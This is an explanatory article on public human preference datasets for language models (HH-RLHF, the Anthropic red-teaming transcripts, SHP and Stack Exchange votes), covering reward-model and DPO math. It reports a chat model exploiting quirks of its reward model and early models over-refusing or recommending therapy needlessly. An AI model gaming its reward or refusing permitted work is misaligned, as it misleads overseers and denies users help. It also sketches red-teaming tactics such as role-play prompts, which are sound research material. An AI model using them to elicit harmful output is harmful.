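# Public human-labelled preference datasets for language models, from HH-RLHF to HelpSteer3 and PRISM

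## What preference data is and how models learn from it

Preference data records people's choices between replies from a language model. Companies that build chat models first train them to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then usually train them on examples of good answers. Finally, they train the models on preference data to make them more likely to give the kinds of reply people pick. This last step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The companies keep most of their preference data private, so open research relies on a small number of public datasets.

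The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two replies to it, and a label marking which reply a person preferred. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One reply suggests a polite acknowledgement and drafts a short apology with a new date. The other suggests that the student plead a lack of time and adds that professors have to live with it. The polite reply is labelled "chosen" and the curt one "rejected". The annotator only has to pick between the two replies. An annotator is anyone whose judgment becomes a label, whether a paid worker, a volunteer or an ordinary user.

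Real pairs are often much closer than this. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces two replies with nearly the same content that ChatGPT showed side by side for a user to choose between. The label is also only relative, so when both replies are wrong, the chosen one is just the less wrong of the two.

### Why people compare replies instead of writing them

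The usual argument for collecting preferences is that judging is easier than writing. Most people can say which of two poems is better without being able to write either. The effort saved depends on the task. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) hired contractors to answer questions using a text-based web browser and to compare answers that a model had written using the same browser. Writing an answer took about 15 minutes on average and comparing two took about 10, so comparing saved only about a third of the time. These comparisons were unusually laborious because the contractors had references to check.

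A second argument is that comparisons can help a model do better than the people it imitates. A model that only imitates human answers should do about as well as the people who wrote them. The best WebGPT model also used comparisons. It wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a model of human preferences scored highest. People preferred its answers to the contractors' own 56% of the time.

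Imitation also treats every departure from the human text in much the same way. As Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an invented fact and a harmless synonym both count as errors. They trained one summarizer on comparisons and another, ten times larger, on human-written summaries alone. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, and the larger model's 43% of the time. The team could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality written summaries, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same effort would have done if spent on writing.

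### Turning choices into scores

A choice is not a number, and training needs a number. Nearly everyone gets one from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each reply has a score, r, and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one reply to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

With equal scores, the probability is 50%. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 100% but never reaches it. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by supposing that an annotator perceives each reply's score plus some random error and picks the reply with the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the formula above.

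A reward model is a language model that researchers have adapted to produce this score. Stiennon and colleagues took a model that could already summarize, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it on their pairs. The training minimizes a loss, a measure of how badly the scores fit the labels:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))]

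If the reward model scores reply A one point above reply B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. If the annotator preferred A, the loss is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If the annotator preferred B, the loss is about 1.31, and training will narrow the gap between the scores and eventually put B above A.

| A's lead over B | Probability that A is preferred | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B |
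|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

As the last column shows, a wrong label on an easy pair produces a much larger loss than a wrong label on a close one, so careless labels on obvious cases distort the scores most. To handle ties, Nakano and colleagues counted each tie as half a vote for each answer, which makes the loss smallest when the two scores are equal.

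The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every reply's score changes nothing, and a raw reward of 4 has no meaning by itself. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

The more serious assumption is that one number per reply is enough. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that real preferences violate the conditions that would justify a single score, because they drift over time, depend on how someone frames the choice, and can be circular. They also vary between people. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer reply A to reply B, the best-fitting gap between the replies' scores is about one point. The gap is the same whether all 100 found the choice close or two groups held firm, opposite views, so the scores don't distinguish these cases.

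Reward models are also fairly inaccurate. *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, put their accuracy on unseen pairs at 65–75% in 2023. More data improves accuracy slowly. In Stiennon and colleagues' tests, doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1%.

### Turning scores into a better model

In standard RLHF the chat model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to earn higher scores. Pushing too hard on an imperfect score backfires. Stiennon and colleagues found that light optimization improved their summaries, while heavy optimization made them worse even as the predicted preference stayed high. To hold the model back, they subtracted a penalty for drifting from where it started:

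reward = r(reply) − β log [π(reply) / π_ref(reply)]

Here π(reply) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the reply, π_ref(reply) is the probability that the frozen starting model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches a similar goal without a separate reward model. It relies on a piece of algebra. For any set of scores, Zeng and colleagues give the exact form of the model that does best under this kind of penalty: it multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, the equation gives the score in terms of probabilities. A reply's score is β log [π(reply) / π_ref(reply)], plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both replies in a pair share a prompt, so that term cancels. Putting the result into the reward-model loss gives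 the DPO loss, where σ(z) stands for 1 / (1 + e^−z):

DPO loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

Training raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers the probability of the rejected one, both measured against the starting model, which serves as the reference. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that work this way. Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so every pair has a loss of 0.69. With β at 0.1, suppose training makes the chosen reply 148 times as likely as before and the rejected reply 1/148 as likely. The implied score gap is then one point and the loss is 0.31, as in the earlier example. Over a reply of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), a factor of 148 amounts to a change of about 5% in the probability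 of each token.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it also decreases when both replies become less likely, provided the rejected reply's likelihood drops more.

### Pairs, rankings, ratings and votes

Both losses take pairs, but annotators do not always produce them. Even when annotators compare two responses directly, they often record more than which one they prefer. WebGPT's contractors chose from five options, ranging from "A much better" to "B much better", and Nakano and colleagues then merged "much better" with "better" for training.

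A ranking puts several replies to one prompt in order. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used rankings to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Every two replies in a ranking make a pair, so four replies yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. Ranking produces many pairs with little labelling effort, but the pairs are not independent judgments, because one misplaced reply among nine can put up to eight pairs in the wrong order.

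An attribute rating scores one reply on one quality, such as correctness or verbosity, often from 1 to 5. A common way to make preference pairs from these ratings is to match the highest-rated reply to a prompt with a random lower-rated one. Replies with equal scores don't form a pair. If there are several attributes, whoever builds the pairs has to decide how much each counts. Suppose reply A scores 4 for correctness and 2 for conciseness, while reply B scores 3 and 4. B is preferred if the scores are added, but A is preferred if only correctness counts, so the "human preference" in the pair depends partly on the weights someone chose.

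Votes are the loosest form of preference data. On a question-and-answer site, researchers can treat the answer with more upvotes as chosen and the one with fewer as rejected, though Jiang and colleagues warn that labels from such simple rules are noisy and need filtering. A thumbs-up in a chat window is harder to use because it rates a single reply, which can form a pair only if another reply to the same prompt got a thumbs-down. Some training methods learn directly from single votes.

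### The open data before 2022

OpenAI released the two main early sets, and each covered one task. Stiennon and colleagues published 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a later paper on AI feedback, gives the total as 92,000 pairs, perhaps because it includes some of the evaluation data.) Stiennon's team trained its annotators closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work. Annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, which suggests that many pairs had no clear winner.

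The WebGPT release holds 19,578 of the roughly 21,500 comparisons that Nakano and colleagues collected. About 98% of the questions in the full collection came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators marked which claims in each answer had support from a reliable reference or from common knowledge, then gave an overall verdict, and only the verdict went into training. Only 56 contractors supplied the project's data, and five of them did about half the work.

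Neither dataset helps much with requests for code or requests that a model should refuse. InstructGPT's data came closer to covering general use. Ouyang and colleagues had a team of 40 contractors, and their reward-model data covered 33,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI did not release the rankings. It published its instructions to annotators but later took them down; Lambert hosts a recovered copy.

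Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the first general release, followed in April 2022. In the accompanying paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) credited the summary comparisons with helping their work and hoped that such releases would become standard practice. That has not happened, and as of 2026 Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it.

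### Why so little human data is public

Cost is the obvious reason. Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches for six weeks, and buyers should expect to discard much of the early work. Meta bought over a million comparisons for Llama 2, its 2023 chat model, according to Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service*. Lambert estimates that they cost about $8 million, revised down from $20 million after an error over prompts and conversation turns. This is an outside guess, but it works out at under $8 per comparison, which fits the 2026 range.

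Cost alone doesn't explain why so little preference data is public, since companies that have already paid for it could still publish it. Vendors' default contracts often forbid publication. Buyers also have their own reason to keep the data private. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that leading labs treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Preference data is also less useful to others than to the lab that paid for it. Lambert advises collecting preferences on replies from the model being trained or closely related models, because models differ in how they write. For almost anyone who downloads a public dataset, the pairs are off-policy, meaning that other models or people wrote the replies.

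Many teams avoid these problems by using AI-labelled preference data, in which a language model decides which reply is better. The best-known example is UltraFeedback, for which GPT-4 judged four replies to each of about 64,000 prompts, according to OpenTrain AI's *RLAIF vs RLHF*. Each AI label costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but carry the labelling model's biases.

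## How HH-RLHF was collected from paid workers in live conversation

Anthropic built HH-RLHF by paying people to chat with its early models and choose between replies during the conversation. HH stands for "helpful and harmless", and the dataset has a part for each. For the helpfulness part, workers asked a model for help and picked the better of two replies. For the harmlessness part, they tried to make the model misbehave and picked the more harmful reply.

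### The interface, one turn at a time

A worker typed a message into a chat window, such as a question, a request to edit text or a decision to talk over. A model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) returned two replies, A and B. The worker chose between them on a scale from strong preference for A to strong preference for B, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. The worker then wrote a follow-up and compared two more replies. According to Bai and colleagues, a typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

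Each comparison became a preference pair, with the whole conversation up to that point as its prompt, so pairs from the same conversation share much of their text. If conversations averaged four pairs each, the roughly 169,000 released pairs would come from only about 42,000 conversations.

The worker who judged the replies had also asked the question, and so knew what kind of answer would have been useful. But this arrangement makes quality hard to check. Researchers usually give several annotators some of the same items, then compare their labels with each other and with a prepared key. This didn't suit open-ended conversations with models that kept changing. Bai's team tried having workers review one another's conversations, but workers who raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because the replies on those subjects were harder to tell apart.

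The scale recorded how strongly each worker felt, but the team used that information only to drop every comparison with the weakest available preference. The dataset therefore has no ties, and mild preferences count as much as overwhelming ones.

### What instructions the workers had

Bai's team mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, because they wanted to test a training method rather than settle how an assistant should behave. They hoped that a varied dataset drawing on the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

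On a linked page, workers on the helpfulness task were advised to reward thoughtful, honest attempts to help, to check specific facts, and to press a button near the middle of the scale when two replies were equally good or bad. In one example, a person asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. A reply quoting $317 is "terrible" because the model had no access to prices. A reply admitting that the model can't search the internet is good, and one that adds that such tickets probably cost a few hundred dollars is better. According to the page, the model should also politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, so the helpfulness labels probably contain some preference for harmlessness too.

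The guidance on harm was looser. In the task window, the researchers asked workers to get the model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Partway through the project they sent their regular workers further ideas, such as telling the model that yesterday's advice on robbing a bank had been helpful and asking for more. They also suggested treating factual errors about important information as harmful. A rejected reply in the harmlessness part may therefore be abusive, useful to a criminal or factually wrong.

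The workers' attacks varied just as much. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues audited the dataset from outside Anthropic in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) and grouped the attacks into ten topics, including racist language, theft, privacy and drugs. One group had no obvious connection with harm and included a question about whether time flows only forward. In other attacks, workers asked about bestiality and violent crime. The files don't mark severity, so a pair about alphabet soup counts as much in training as one about a violent crime.

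### Who the annotators were

Bai and colleagues first invited US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks. These workers had "master" status, a qualification for people with a strong record on the site. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data in the first phase. The researchers read the workers' conversations, judged how sophisticated and varied the conversations were, and drew up a list of "select" workers to keep.

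The researchers did not screen workers on the quality of their labels. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge replies well, and writing was much easier to spot-check than labels. The guess looks doubtful, since the researchers later found that they agreed with the workers on only about 63% of a sample of pairs.

The select group had about 30 people. Roughly half came from Upwork, a freelancing site where the team could pay by the hour. The rest came from MTurk, which pays by the task and so rewards speed, and they produced 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. A larger pool of MTurk workers, who also had master status, took part less regularly and mainly did the harmlessness task. The team tried to pay everyone significantly more than California's minimum wage.

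Of the 28 select workers who answered a demographic survey, 19 were white, 20 had a college degree or higher, and none was 55 or older. The larger pool was somewhat older and also mostly white. The team had tried opening the work to MTurk's general and international workers, but judged the quality much lower from spot checks, without a systematic comparison. Restricting the pool to US workers probably affected the results. When the researchers asked a trained model whether two men should be allowed to marry, it answered with US law and US opinion polls, which the team attributed to training in English by US-based workers.

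### Three tranches of helpfulness data

The team collected the helpfulness data in three tranches, each with better models than the last.

The base tranche used a model with no preference training. The researchers had trained an ordinary language model to respond as if every conversation opened with examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, a technique they call context distillation.

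For the second tranche, Anthropic trained a reward model on the base data and used it to pick the best replies from a set of candidates, usually 16. This is called rejection sampling, or best-of-16. The WebGPT team had done much the same with 64 candidates.

The online data came from models that had been through RLHF. Over about five weeks, the team trained new versions roughly once a week on the growing dataset and gave them to workers, often several at a time to keep the replies varied. Upwork workers could also rewrite a reply, and the team recorded the edited version as preferred to the original. Some replies are therefore partly human-written, though edits affected less than 10% of the online data.

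As the replies improved, they became harder to tell apart. The team's final reward model picked the preferred reply 74% of the time on base data, 70% on rejection-sampling data and 67% on online data. The later data was still useful for training. In a controlled test, workers clearly preferred a chat model trained with about 44,000 comparisons drawn evenly from all three tranches to one trained with the same number from the base data alone. The test doesn't show whether the rejection-sampling or online data helped more, because the mixture contained equal amounts of both.

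The counts in the paper don't quite match the released files. *CLHA* (2024), a paper on a training method, gives the exact size of each file:

| Part of the dataset | Comparisons in Bai and colleagues' paper | Released training pairs | Released test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, base | 44,000 | 43,835 | 2,354 |
| Helpfulness, rejection sampling | 52,000 | 52,421 | 2,749 |
| Helpfulness, online | 22,000 | 22,007 | 1,137 |
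| Harmlessness, base | 42,000 | 42,537 | 2,312 |
| Harmlessness, rejection sampling | 2,000 | none | none |
| Total | 162,000 | 160,800 | 8,552 |

The paper's rounded figures match the training files alone, so they evidently exclude the test pairs, which make up about 5% of the release. The other difference is the 2,000 harmlessness comparisons collected with rejection sampling. Anthropic describes the released harmlessness data as coming only from the base models, so it seems never to have released these comparisons. It released only the helpfulness data in April 2022 and added the harmlessness pairs later.

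Studies that report using HH-RLHF may use quite different amounts of its data. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses only the harmlessness part. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still calls the dataset a standard benchmark and uses 70,781 training pairs after removing long ones.

### Why workers picked the more harmful reply

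In the harmlessness task, workers did red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its failures. The worker made a provocative request, saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The conversation continued from that reply, so it tended to become more harmful with each turn.

The researchers wanted workers to be able to trick and exploit the model as fully as possible, and continuing from a refusal would have ended many attacks early. Two replies per turn also gave workers two chances to get something harmful. In early versions of the task, workers had to provoke harm while picking the less harmful reply, which confused some of them into making mistakes.

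A reward model needs to give harmful replies lower scores, so "chosen" in the released harmlessness files marks the less harmful reply, which is the one the worker did not pick. This is easy to get wrong because Anthropic describes each line of the files only as containing a "chosen" and a "rejected" text. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for example, describes workers as choosing the more harmless of two replies, which matches the label but reverses what the workers did.

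At each turn, the conversation continued from the "rejected" reply instead of the "chosen" one. By the third turn, the prompt usually contains two replies that a worker had picked for being worse. The data therefore has almost no examples of a model handling a hostile conversation well over several turns.

Bai and colleagues came to regard this as a mistake for training purposes. They wanted a model that would behave like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it, but their data mostly showed the model what to avoid. A flat refusal scored very well on harmful prompts and was much easier to learn. Some early models overreacted, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They advised others training harmless assistants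 to have workers mainly choose the reply that improves the conversation.

The less harmful of two replies can also be a bad reply. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the "chosen" harmlessness conversations, a tenth of the total, and sorted them by the model's behaviour:

- In 11.8%, the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem with the request.
- In 44.5%, the model was harmless only because it failed. It wrote nonsense, repeated the question or didn't understand.
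- In 43.7%, the chosen reply was itself harmful, and the worker's other option was worse.

Only one researcher read each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap between the first figure and the other two is too large for that to matter much. The labels only say which of two replies was better, so they aren't necessarily wrong, but a model trained to imitate the chosen replies would imitate a good deal of nonsense and abuse.

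### Training on one part and testing on the other

Bai and colleagues tested how far the two parts of the data conflict. They trained each reward model on 42,000 comparisons, varying the share of helpfulness data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Models trained on only one part scored well below the 50% expected from guessing when tested on the other, which means they ranked most of those pairs the wrong way round.

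This is probably because the two parts reward opposite kinds of answer. The fuller, more direct answer usually wins when a user wants help, but it is usually the more harmful one when a user wants instructions for a burglary. A reward model trained only on ordinary requests will therefore tend to score the more harmful answer to such requests higher. A reward model trained on harmlessness data learns to score refusals and non-answers highly, though these lose in most helpfulness comparisons.

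Some such conflict is unavoidable, since a model can't both give and withhold the same instructions. But Bai's team thought their collection method made it worse, and the audit supports them. If workers had more often chosen between a blunt refusal and a thoughtful one, the harmlessness data would have rewarded some of the same qualities as the helpfulness data.

Training reward models on both parts together mostly solved the problem, especially for larger models. When the researchers made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by 1.5% for the largest. They suspected that larger models were better at distinguishing harmful requests from ordinary ones and could then apply a different standard to each.

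### Accuracy, calibration and broken links

The team also measured how accuracy grows with more data and larger reward models. For the helpfulness data they fitted a rough formula, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual in the field, doubling the data adds about one percentage point and doubling the model's size adds about half a point. The figure for data is close to the one Stiennon and colleagues found for summaries. If the trend held that far, going from 72% to 80% through data alone would take about 200 times as many comparisons. The trend may not hold for other data, since the HH-RLHF team found much less regular trends when they trained on the summary comparisons.

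They also checked whether the reward models were well calibrated. If a model is well calibrated, then among all the pairs where its scores imply a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring reply, people prefer that reply 73% of the time. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on both parts were slightly underconfident.

Calibration got worse for replies with very high scores, which reinforcement learning pushes a model towards. To see the effect, the researchers split their data in two, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a chat model to raise its score from only the first. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave higher scores than the second. The chat model had started to exploit quirks of the first reward model instead of improving.

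A well-calibrated reward model predicts what the workers would prefer, including their mistakes. Workers often preferred replies with broken web links, even though the instructions warned that the language model invented websites and they could have checked with a single click. The reward models had a similar weakness. The best one got 86% right on a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, against an average of 75% for people, but it was confidently wrong in three cases. In all three, it scored a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. The worst of these answers gave the wrong number of electors in an explanation of US presidential elections.

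The chat models from this work did well for 2022. RLHF improved the larger models' scores on almost all the standard language tests the team tried, but lowered the smaller models' scores. Workers preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai's team warned against reading much into this, because the writers had also supplied the prompts and many of the prompts were easy. The same model also made a basic error, telling the researchers that five is greater than seven. A model trained on HH-RLHF today learns from choices between replies by models of roughly this standard or below.

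### The red-teaming transcripts

In August 2022 Anthropic added a second dataset to the same online repository, containing 38,961 transcripts of attacks on its models. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe how they gathered the transcripts between November 2021 and June 2022. The two datasets partly share a source. Nearly half of the attacks, 17,739, were on a 52-billion-parameter model guided only by examples of good behaviour, and the workers' choices in those conversations were the training data for the harmlessness reward model.

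Before each attack, the worker wrote a short description of the plan. The conversation usually lasted one to four turns, and at each turn the worker made the same choice between two replies. The worker then rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). On MTurk, workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. About 50 of the 324 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Some workers saved time by using a template to ask for an insulting term for one group after another, so many transcripts are near-duplicates.

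The attacks covered models of three sizes and four types: a plain language model, one with examples of good behaviour in its prompt, one using rejection sampling to pick harmless replies, and one trained with RLHF. The models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, mostly because they gave evasive replies. Only the RLHF models became harder to attack at larger sizes.

Workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful, but success was partly a matter of opinion. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 transcripts and rated the attacks again. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker, measured by Fleiss's kappa (similar to Cohen's kappa, but for more than two raters), was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the scale to success or failure.

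The collection also has gaps. The researchers saw no attempts to get the models to write malicious code. They knew from their own testing that a model would produce offensive text if asked to play a malevolent character, but this kind of attack is missing from the released data. They removed conversations that an automatic filter flagged as containing personal details, although the model had made up some of those details.

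Ganguli's team warned that people could use the transcripts to train more harmful models and should not do so. They limited the intended uses to research and to building classifiers that detect harm. The clearest danger is in training a chat model to imitate the assistant's side of these conversations, because wherever the two replies differed, the transcript continued with the one that the worker thought more harmful. The team released the data anyway because it was expensive to collect, with at least $60,000 going to the workers alone, and because they thought the benefit to safety research outweighed the risk.

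### What the files leave out

Each line of the preference files contains two texts and nothing else. They have no field for:

- which worker made the choice
- how strong the preference was
- which model wrote each reply
- whether a worker had edited the reply
- which conversation the pair came from, or when it took place.

The comparisons with the weakest preferences are gone altogether.

The released data doesn't identify workers, so nobody outside Anthropic can measure how much one prolific worker's taste shaped the labels, or test a reward model on people whose choices it hasn't seen. It also omits preference strength, so a researcher who finds a strange label can't tell whether the worker misclicked on an obvious case or had only a slight preference in a close one. The survey of workers doesn't help, because Anthropic collected the answers anonymously and can't link them to labels.

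The red-teaming transcripts have more detail. Each has an anonymous number for the worker, the size and type of the model, the worker's plan and rating, and a harmlessness score from a reward model. A random 1,000 also have topic tags. The transcripts don't include the replies that workers rejected, so they can't be used as preference pairs.

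## How Reddit and Stack Exchange votes were turned into preferences

Anthropic paid people for every comparison in HH-RLHF. On forums such as Reddit and Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), people already ask and answer questions and vote on the answers for free. Turning those votes into preference pairs makes datasets with millions of pairs affordable. People also wrote the replies in these datasets, whereas early language models wrote nearly all the replies in HH-RLHF.

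Reddit and Stack Exchange readers vote on one reply at a time and may never see the other replies, so researchers have to infer a preference between two replies from their vote totals. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, users see two replies side by side and pick one. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, call judgments like the forum votes "found" as opposed to "elicited".

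### Why the later comment has to win

Vote totals aren't directly comparable, because an earlier comment has more time to collect votes. To account for this, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Stanford researchers released in early 2023, keeps a pair of top-level comments (direct replies to the post) only if the higher-scoring one was posted later. That comment scored higher despite having less time to be seen. If the earlier comment scored higher, its extra exposure might be the whole explanation.

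Suppose someone asks how to keep a bread crust crisp and gets three comments. The one posted at 9 am ends up with a score of 40, the one at 11 am with 90, and the one at 3 pm with 60.

| Pair | Higher score | Later comment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 am (40) and 11 am (90) | 11 am | 11 am | Kept, with the 11 am comment as chosen |
| 9 am (40) and 3 pm (60) | 3 pm | 3 pm | Kept, with the 3 pm comment as chosen |
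| 11 am (90) and 3 pm (60) | 11 am | 3 pm | Discarded |

Readers may have preferred the 11 am comment to the 3 pm one, but the scores can't show it. The rule discards many correct preferences to avoid some false ones.

One line of the dataset's documentation gives the rule about comment timing backwards, which matters to anyone rebuilding the dataset. The files record how many seconds after the rejected comment the chosen one was posted. This number is never negative, so the chosen comment was never posted before the rejected one.

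### What SHP contains

SHP has 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). The researchers looked for subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where people mostly ask questions, value helpful answers and rely on more than personal experience. A few subjects make up much of the dataset. The engineering forum supplies 62,888 pairs, and cooking and baking together supply a quarter of the total. A forum for questions about fictional worlds has more than twice as many pairs as the main science forum. AskHistorians, whose moderators expect answers to cite sources, supplies less than 1%.

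The dataset contains 385,000 pairs, not 385,000 posts as *Predicting Helpful Responses* (Stevens, 2023) states. Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts in a subreddit, so the dataset's creators started from those and searched for similar ones, collecting at most 7,500 posts per subreddit. The 18 subreddits therefore supplied at most 135,000 posts, which means an average of at least 2.8 pairs per post. Many pairs share a post, and often a comment too.

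The researchers also required a score of at least 10 for the post and 2 for each comment. They left out edited posts, adult content, and comments by moderators or by the person who had asked the question. They removed web addresses from links and kept only the linked words. A comment that won votes for linking to a good source may therefore lack what voters liked most about it.

Each line of the files gives the post, both comments, their scores and posting times, and the label, whereas HH-RLHF gives only a pair of texts. The extra fields let other researchers apply their own stricter rules, but the files contain no information about the voters.

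Each SHP pair also has a score ratio, the chosen comment's score divided by the rejected one's. In the bread example, the 11 am comment beats the 9 am one by a ratio of 2.25, and the 3 pm comment beats it by 1.5. SHP's creators treat this ratio as a measure of the preference's strength. They suggest training only on pairs above some ratio, such as 2, and limiting the number of pairs from any one post. When they did this with the cooking data, using at most five pairs per post, the model became more accurate on test pairs with ratios below 3.5 and did no worse on the rest. They also recommend making few passes through the data, because a model can easily memorize comments that keep reappearing.

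The ratio doesn't show how many votes it is based on. Scores of 400 and 200 give a ratio of 2, but so do scores of 4 and 2, where two more votes for the lower-scoring comment would have produced a tie. It would be safer to also require a minimum number of votes.

### SteamSHP and SHP-2

The same group trained two reward models, called SteamSHP, on SHP and the helpfulness data from HH-RLHF. The 3-billion-parameter model picks the preferred reply in 72.8% of test pairs, and the 780-million-parameter model does so in 72.0%.

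Accuracy varies much more by subject. The creators expect a model of the larger size, trained on all of SHP, to score from 65% to 80% depending on the subreddit. They also warn that a model trained on one forum does poorly on an unrelated one, such as when a model trained on cooking judges advice about cars. This is presumably partly because the model lacks knowledge of cars, and may also be partly because the two communities like different kinds of answer.

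Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* (2023) applied the timestamp rule much more widely, collecting 4.8 million preferences from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites. The entry requirements are looser for Stack Exchange because its moderators are stricter. A question needs a score of only 5, and answers with negative scores can stay in. A negative score on Stack Exchange more likely means that the answer is wrong, which is worth learning from, whereas on Reddit it might just mean that the comment was offensive. However, the score ratio doesn't clearly measure the strength of a preference when a pair includes a negative score.

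### Scoring answers on Stack Exchange

Anthropic had used Stack Exchange votes before either Stanford dataset existed. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave each answer a score based on the logarithm of its upvotes:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer

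Answers with negative votes got a score of −1. For each question, the researchers then sampled two answers with different scores and marked the higher-scoring one as better.

An answer with 3 upvotes scores 2, one with 7 scores 3, and one with 15 scores 4, so each extra point takes about twice as many votes. Answers with 7 and 10 upvotes both score 3 and can't form a pair, so the rounding filters out close calls, much as a minimum score ratio would. Acceptance raises the score about as much as doubling the votes does, so an accepted answer with 3 upvotes ties with an unaccepted one with 7. This gives the person who asked the question a good deal of weight, which seems reasonable if the aim is to measure helpfulness.

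The recipe does not correct for posting time, and neither did Anthropic when it made 1.1 million Reddit pairs by comparing upvotes. Anthropic first trained reward models on these pairs, along with 5.8 million from Stack Exchange and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. It then trained them on smaller, more carefully labelled datasets.

The first stage helped only when the model also learned to predict the text of the better answer. A model trained only to rank the pairs usually did worse afterwards than one that had skipped the stage. Askell and colleagues suspected that ranking alone taught the model shallow cues, such as length, that didn't carry over to other tasks.

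Anthropic didn't release its forum pairs. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, later published a Stack Exchange collection made by its H4 team. It has 10 million questions with at least two answers each, according to the GitHub list *awesome llm human preference datasets*. Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired* turns that collection into pairs, with at most ten from any question. Five answers with different scores already make ten pairs, so the limit keeps questions with dozens of answers from dominating the dataset.

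*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is the largest test of the approach so far. The team first trained separate copies of the same model on 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. The Stack Exchange model did best on all five benchmarks. On pairs labelled by Chatbot Arena users, for instance, it got 62.8% right, compared with 55.1% for the Reddit model. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics forum got 62.9%, so what models learn from these votes isn't tied to the subject matter.

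The team then trained on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. With more data, the reward models got steadily better at spotting well-written answers that contained errors or didn't address the question, but not steadily better at predicting people's subjective preferences. Starting from one of these models improved later training on ordinary human-labelled data, especially when there was little of it.

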